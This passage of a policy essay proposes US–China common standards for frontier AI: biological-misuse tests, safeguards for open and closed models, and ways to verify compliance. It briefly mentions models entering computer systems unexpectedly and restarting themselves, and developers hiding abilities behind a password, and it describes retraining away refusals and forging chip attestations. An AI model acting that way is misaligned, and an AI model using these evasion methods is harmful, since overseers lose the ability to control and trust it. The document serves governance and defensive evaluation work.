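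This evidence is promising but limited, because the largest Chinese models are hundreds of times bigger than the filtered models. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if they were given it, so an attacker with the right papers and a search tool might get round the filter. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, since a model that is good at repairing software has learned much of what it needs to attack it. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so a regulator that first sees the finished model cannot require filtering without making the developer restart training.

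**Safeguards that resist modification.** Researchers have also tried to train models so that attempts to remove their refusals fail or ruin the model. Some early methods seemed to work until other researchers slightly changed the attack, for example by using different training settings, so no rule should depend on these methods yet. A better rule would have independent testers spend a fixed amount of money and time trying to remove the safeguards, and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. The budget should at least match what a serious criminal group could afford.

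American and Chinese specialists could work together on both techniques, which meet Matt Sheehan's test for what rivals can share because they make a model safer without making it much more capable. The United States would also benefit if Chinese developers adopted the techniques first, because American companies use many Chinese models.

The two governments could agree on what developers must prevent and let open and closed developers prevent it in different ways.

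| Aim | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep criminals from getting dangerous help | Safeguards hold up against skilled testers | Model lacks the ability even after testers retrain it |
| Notice misuse | Monitor accounts and keep records for a fixed time | Run a contact point for reports and check popular modified versions |
| Respond to a serious flaw | Repair or withdraw the model | Stop distributing it, publish a corrected version, and warn hosting sites and known large users |

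Hosting sites can take on some of the work. MacCarthy suggests that the United States require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed certain safety tests before they host it. The sites would not have to monitor every user, but people could still get untested models elsewhere.

In the table's first row, the same aim leads to a stricter limit for open models. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that a closed model's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get dangerous help, and monitoring stops half of the rest. Then 2.5 percent of attempts succeed. If anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, nothing stops those attempts, so to be equally safe the open model would have to give only a fortieth as much dangerous help. The closed developer's advantage shrinks if its safeguards are weaker than it claims, and disappears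 if thieves steal the weights. American developers should therefore have to prove both their safeguards and their security before they benefit from a looser limit.

The measures in the table's two lower rows cannot make open and closed models equally safe. A warning to hosting sites helps honest users, but the person most likely to misuse a model is also the least likely to replace it with a safer one. This matters little for most models, because they cannot do much harm. But if a model could help someone cause mass deaths, no duty on an open developer after release can replace the power to withdraw it. The two governments would have to agree that developers must keep such models closed, or accept that anyone can obtain them.

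## Agreeing common standards and checking them

A rule that the most dangerous models must stay closed would be one of the hardest common standards to agree on. Others could be much more modest. The table lists five possible common standards, starting with the easiest.

| What becomes common | Example | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One definition of "open-weight model" in both languages | Officials must agree on meanings |
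| Test methods | The same scoring rules and number of attempts | Testers reveal how they work |
| Capability thresholds | A line beyond which a model helps amateurs too much | A result can count against one's own developers |
| Required safeguards | Testers with a fixed budget must fail to get round them | Developers pay, and open and closed ones pay differently |
| Limits on development | No training run above an agreed size | Each side gives up a possible lead |

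The biggest step is from comparing test methods to agreeing on thresholds. Two teams can compare methods for years without any consequence for a company, but once both governments agree that a certain result is too dangerous, a Chinese or American model can fail the test.

### Three ways to bring rules together

Suppose both governments want developers to test whether a model helps amateurs make a virus. They could adopt identical rules. They could agree to mutual recognition, so that American officials, for example, would accept a Chinese institute's test of Moonshot's next model. Or each could write its own rule with the same aim and tell the other what it contains.

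Under identical rules, both governments would need the legal power to enforce the text and would have to renegotiate it whenever the technology changed. A text that both called voluntary might also soon become compulsory in China while remaining optional in the United States. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that American developers still largely regulate themselves after the September accord. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect Chinese officials to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials will.

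Mutual recognition requires the most trust, because a mistake or a lie by the other side's testers lets a dangerous model into one's own market. It also requires laws on who may test and what happens when a tester cheats. About thirty countries, including the United States but not China, recognise each other's security certificates for ordinary computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. Since the two countries do not recognise each other's certificates under this arrangement even for products such as firewalls, they are unlikely to start with frontier models.

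Mutual recognition also removes a second check. If each country's test misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and the misses are independent, 1 percent of dangerous models would pass both tests. At least 10 percent would be approved if passing one test were enough.

Parallel national rules require the least trust because neither government relies on the other's testers. The two rules can drift apart as each country reinterprets its own, but they still look like the best way to start on thresholds. Identical wording makes more sense for vocabulary, and mutual recognition can wait until the two countries' testers have repeatedly reached the same results.

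### What the existing texts contain

The closest thing to an American standard is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Its voluntary guidance sets out seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it, and lets developers decide how to meet them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) puts risk thresholds first among five suggested improvements. No final version of the institute's draft seems to have appeared, and Trump has revoked the Biden order that supplied its main definition. CAISI's later reports on Chinese models show how it tests models but set no rules for developers.

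China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released in September 2025, is not binding either. It covers nearly thirty risks, by Sheehan and Singer's count. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. TC260 had published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework's first version only four months after that version appeared. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Sheehan and Singer think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and were not preparing an international agreement.

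TC260 already uses numerical pass marks, though mostly for content. Under its 2024 requirements for generative AI services, at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Chinese regulators are therefore used to pass-fail tests for models.

Some companies have gone further than their governments. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully improves novices' ability to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The closest Chinese equivalent is the framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets yellow and red lines. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover red-teaming but set no capability thresholds. Zhipu also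 joined the pledges that mostly Western developers made at the Seoul summit that year, although the Chinese government did not join the summit's intergovernmental statement.

The United States and China both take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The committee has published a vocabulary and a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors use to certify companies. The standard covers a company's procedures, so a company can be certified without testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a research agenda by scientists from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meeting in Beijing in 2024, set out red lines for AI, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons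 of mass destruction.

| Text | Status | Closest thing to a threshold for biological help | Most useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute draft | Voluntary, unfinished | "Substantially" easier for non-experts | Definitions |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Non-binding, but leads to standards | None | Advice on training data |
| TC260's 2024 requirements | Regulators use them when they clear services | Pass marks, mostly for content | Experience with pass marks |
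| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Company policy | Meaningful help to novices, compared with 2021 | A fixed baseline |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Voluntary framework | Yellow and red lines | A response in two stages |
| ISO/IEC standards | Voluntary; auditors can certify some | None | Vocabulary and audit routines |
| Singapore Consensus | Research agenda | None | A shared list of open problems |
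| Beijing red lines | Scientists' statement | "Substantially" greater ability | Wording that scientists on both sides signed |

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) went through 44 American and Chinese documents line by line in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the broadest comparison of the two countries' documents. They found considerable overlap, but this finding deserves some caution because about two thirds of the documents were Chinese, the team did not formally measure whether different readers would classify a passage the same way, and many of the American passages came from the Biden order that Trump has revoked.

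### One risk compared: help with biological weapons

The two governments' texts are most alike in describing what a model might help someone do. The American draft takes from Biden's order the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use such weapons. Framework 2.0, as quoted in China Daily, refers to extremists or terrorists who could learn to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" them. Both texts therefore cover every stage from design to use.

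The American wording defines the dangerous user by skill, as a non-expert, while the Chinese wording defines the user by motive, as an extremist. A trained virologist who joins a terrorist group fits only the Chinese wording, and a reckless student may fit only the American one. Testers can recruit people with a given level of skill, but they cannot measure how much a model helps people with bad intentions, so a common test should use skill.

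The two texts also use different baselines. The American draft covers only the additional risk that a model creates, so a model that merely repeats published information would not count. The Chinese drafters worry that the model contains the knowledge at all, and they advise developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. A developer could follow that advice and still fail to satisfy the American draft, because a model trained without the dangerous papers might still help an amateur through ordinary laboratory work.

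Coverage is also a problem. The American definition applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) pointed out that some biological AI models fall outside it. The definition of biological AI models that the centre used in 2025 covers those that help to analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions. The Chinese system grades risk by a model's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. A small laboratory tool with few users might get a low grade for scale even if an expert could do great harm with it.

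Neither government's text contains a number. "Substantially" could mean that a model doubles an amateur's chance of success or raises it by a tenth, so officials could sign a statement using that word and mean very different things by it.

### What "safe and controllable" can mean

Negotiators may be tempted to hide such differences behind a phrase that both presidents like. Chinese leaders often call for AI that is safe and controllable, with small variations in wording. In July Xi promised better laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that an official at the computer emergency centre described Framework 2.0's aim in much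 the same way.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and "controllable" does not specify who has control. An engineer in either country may use "controllable" to mean that an operator can switch the system off. Framework 2.0 includes this meaning when it recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A party official may also want the state to control what the system tells people. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears that AI will escape human control, and therefore the party's control.

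The Trump administration has mostly avoided the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. When American officials talk about controlling AI, they may well mean export controls.

If a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests of 1989, a Chinese content test would probably count the refusal as a success, while CAISI, which has measured how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, might count it as a flaw. Both governments could still say they had tested the model for safety. A common standard should avoid the phrase "tested for safety" and describe the required behaviour, for example that a named operator can stop the system within five minutes and that the system does not restart by itself.

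### A minimal common standard

A first standard for biological misuse could fit on two pages. The numbers in this sketch are starting points for negotiation.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every new frontier model, open or closed, before its developer offers it to the public or publishes its weights. Specialised biological models follow at the first review. |
| Test, step 1 | Testers remove the model's refusals and give it secret written questions about laboratory work with viruses. If it scores below the average of qualified virologists, testing ends. |
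| Test, step 2 | People with a biology degree but little laboratory experience attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Half use the model. The others use the internet, but no AI model newer than a fixed date. |
| Threshold | The model crosses the line unless the trial's 95 percent confidence interval lies wholly below a 15-point rise in the share of people who succeed. |
| Response | A closed model stays unreleased until outside testers with a fixed budget fail to get dangerous help from it. An open model's weights stay unpublished until the model is below the line even after testers retrain it on the same budget. Each government tells the other within seven days that a model has crossed the line. |
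| Record | The model's version and digital fingerprint, the test settings, the number of people, the results with their margins of error, and the response. No dangerous material. |
| Review | After 12 months. The standard stays in force meanwhile. |

The size of the trial matters because the threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, so the model has not helped. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the model would fail because the trial cannot rule out a 15-point rise. With 200 in each group, the margin is about 8 points and the same model would pass.

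A trial with 400 people is expensive and could take months, so a developer should be allowed to skip it by treating its model as over the line. Many would, because strong models already beat human averages on some virology tests and would not get past step 1. Closed developers could then rely on their safeguards. Open developers would have more reason to pay for the trial, since a good result would show that their models were safe and let them publish. The costs would still be unequal.

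Comparing new AI models with older ones from a fixed date keeps testers from missing a large increase that happens in small steps. If they instead compared each new model with the previous one, five models in a row could each add 10 points without crossing a 15-point line, even though the total increase would be 50. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids the same problem.

The last row gives a review date rather than an expiry date, because both sides would have more and more reason to cheat as a known end date approached.

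American law is a bigger obstacle than the text of the standard. No federal rule requires developers to run such a test, so Washington could promise only to apply the standard to models that companies offer for testing. The September accord may provide another way to apply it. Its signatories have promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House statement of 3 December emphasises models that enter computer systems unexpectedly, so biological misuse would have to be added. In China, TC260 could issue the text as a recommended standard, and regulators could then ask developers to meet it when they clear a service. But regulators would also need a way to cover weights that a developer publishes without offering a service.

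### Checking open-weight models

Testing published weights directly is the simplest check, and it can be done now. Either country's testers can download the model, prompt it in secret and try to retrain it, without gaining access to anything that was not already public.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would make this check stronger because changing even one weight gives a different code. If a developer gives its government the fingerprint of the model that passed the test and the government publishes it, anyone can later confirm that the released model is the same one.

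These tests come too late to stop a release, and they can miss an ability that testers fail to draw out or that a developer has hidden behind a password. But they are good at catching a false record. If Chinese testers report that a model is far below the line and American testers find it far above, the two sides have a specific discrepancy to explain.

### Checking closed models

With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for evidence that a test took place. The simplest check is an attestation, a signed statement by the company or its government that the test was done. An attestation can't detect a missing test by itself, but if it is false, prosecutors or the other government have something to act on. An auditor can go further by comparing the test record with the laboratory's logs and interviewing the staff. This can reveal that a test never happened, but it requires showing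 trade secrets to the auditor. Neither government is likely to admit the other's auditors, so each would have to rely on auditors that the other side had approved.

Supervised access would let foreign testers question a model in a secure room while the developer's staff watched. The testers could find dangerous abilities for themselves, but the developer might learn their questions. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testers who can only send questions to a model will miss problems they could find with access to its weights. American and British testers have examined closed models before release, but no such arrangement is known between the United States and China.

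Hardware could reduce the need for trust. Some recent AI chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, which could show that a company is serving customers the same model that passed the test. This works less well when the suspected cheat owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted secret keys from secure processors and could then forge such statements. The attack required physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000, which a government could afford.

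### Checking large training runs

A limit on development would need a different kind of check, because the forbidden model might never leave the laboratory. Inspectors would look for the computing power needed to train it. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size given in China's draft export controls, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days, if each chip ran at 40 percent of its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Such a cluster would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide completely. But many ordinary data centres draw as much, and nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

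In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors could then recompute a few short stretches of the training to check the record. They would also need to know where the chips were, and US export records don't include the chips that China makes for itself.

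In a 2025 review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, including whistleblowers. If each approach caught a secret run only half the time, all six together would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. However, they found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to cheat.

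| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of open weights | Dangerous abilities; a false record | Unpublished models; well-hidden abilities | Almost nothing new | Ready |
| Attestation | Nothing by itself | A determined liar | Very little | Ready |
| Audit | Missing or falsified tests | Records the company hides | Trade secrets, to the auditor | Partly ready; depends on approved auditors |
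| Supervised access | Dangerous abilities of a closed model | Problems visible only in the weights | Some abilities, and perhaps the questions | Used between allies |
| Signed statements from chips | A model swapped after the test | Forgery by whoever owns the machine | Which model is running | Available, but not secure against governments |
| Monitoring of training runs | Large undeclared runs | Small runs; the purpose of a run | Data-centre locations and workloads | Mostly research |

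The draft biological standard can begin with only the first three methods. Monitoring training runs would add little, because someone can retrain an open model for harmful use with far less computing power. A job one ten-thousandth the size of the run above would need 10 chips for about a month.

The standard could still fail without anyone noticing if each country's testers rated their own developers' models just below the threshold. The best evidence that it worked would be a developer delaying or changing a release because of the test, and the other country's testers then reaching the same conclusion about the model.

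### Where to agree it

According to KJZZ, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, saying super intelligence "may be too super". He also opposes global rules, so a bilateral text is the only route that fits both positions. He might still reject the part of the draft that holds back a release, so his officials could begin with the test and the record.

The strongest objection to a bilateral text is that it would affect people everywhere. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The two governments could partly answer this objection by publishing the standard for others to adopt and inviting comments before the first review.

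International standards bodies suit vocabulary and test methods better than thresholds. American and Chinese experts already sit on the same committees, and the standards they produce don't have to be called regulation. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, and a threshold for frontier models could go out of date several times in that period. Some Chinese companies are under American export restrictions. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with them on standards, and the present administration would need to keep those exemptions.

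The United Nations has the widest membership, but the two governments disagree about what it should do. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) list disagreements over the UN's role in AI governance and the values that the rules should reflect among the main obstacles to cooperation. Other countries could still use the UN to discuss a standard that the two governments had already published.

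China has also created its own forum. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the number has since reached 38. China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, but its founders committed it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

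The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among WAICO's founders, although China has invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az. American officials would find WAICO an uncomfortable place to negotiate. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official used its first summit to condemn American military use of AI and "unilateral coercive measures". WAICO has no power to make rules, but it could still spread Chinese practice. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and people who learn to test models with Chinese methods may go on using them. If China adopted a common biological test at home, it could offer that test to WAICO's members without the United States having to join the organization.

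### Whether to aim for common norms at all

MacCarthy and Schonander want no treaty or shared norms for now, so they would do none of this. They favour parallel action, in which neither side would test models or restrain development only because the other did so or made some other concession. They also want any global forum that grows out of the talks to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", something like the networks through which specialised regulators from different countries keep in regular contact.

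Their caution about bargaining is reasonable for development limits and required safeguards, which cost developers money. It applies much less to vocabulary and test methods. If testers in Shanghai adopt CAISI's scoring rule because it works better, the two countries have a common standard without bargaining for it. Xiao sees room for this kind of convergence on evaluation methods, risk classification and release practices.

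Waiting is also risky. Loke and Casper warn in The Wire China that rules each country makes alone will become much harder to align later. TC260 is already drafting standards, and American companies have until the end of January to settle their own. The two governments could therefore compare their biological tests now and decide later whether to adopt a joint threshold. Even if they never agreed on one, each would have a better test for its own use.
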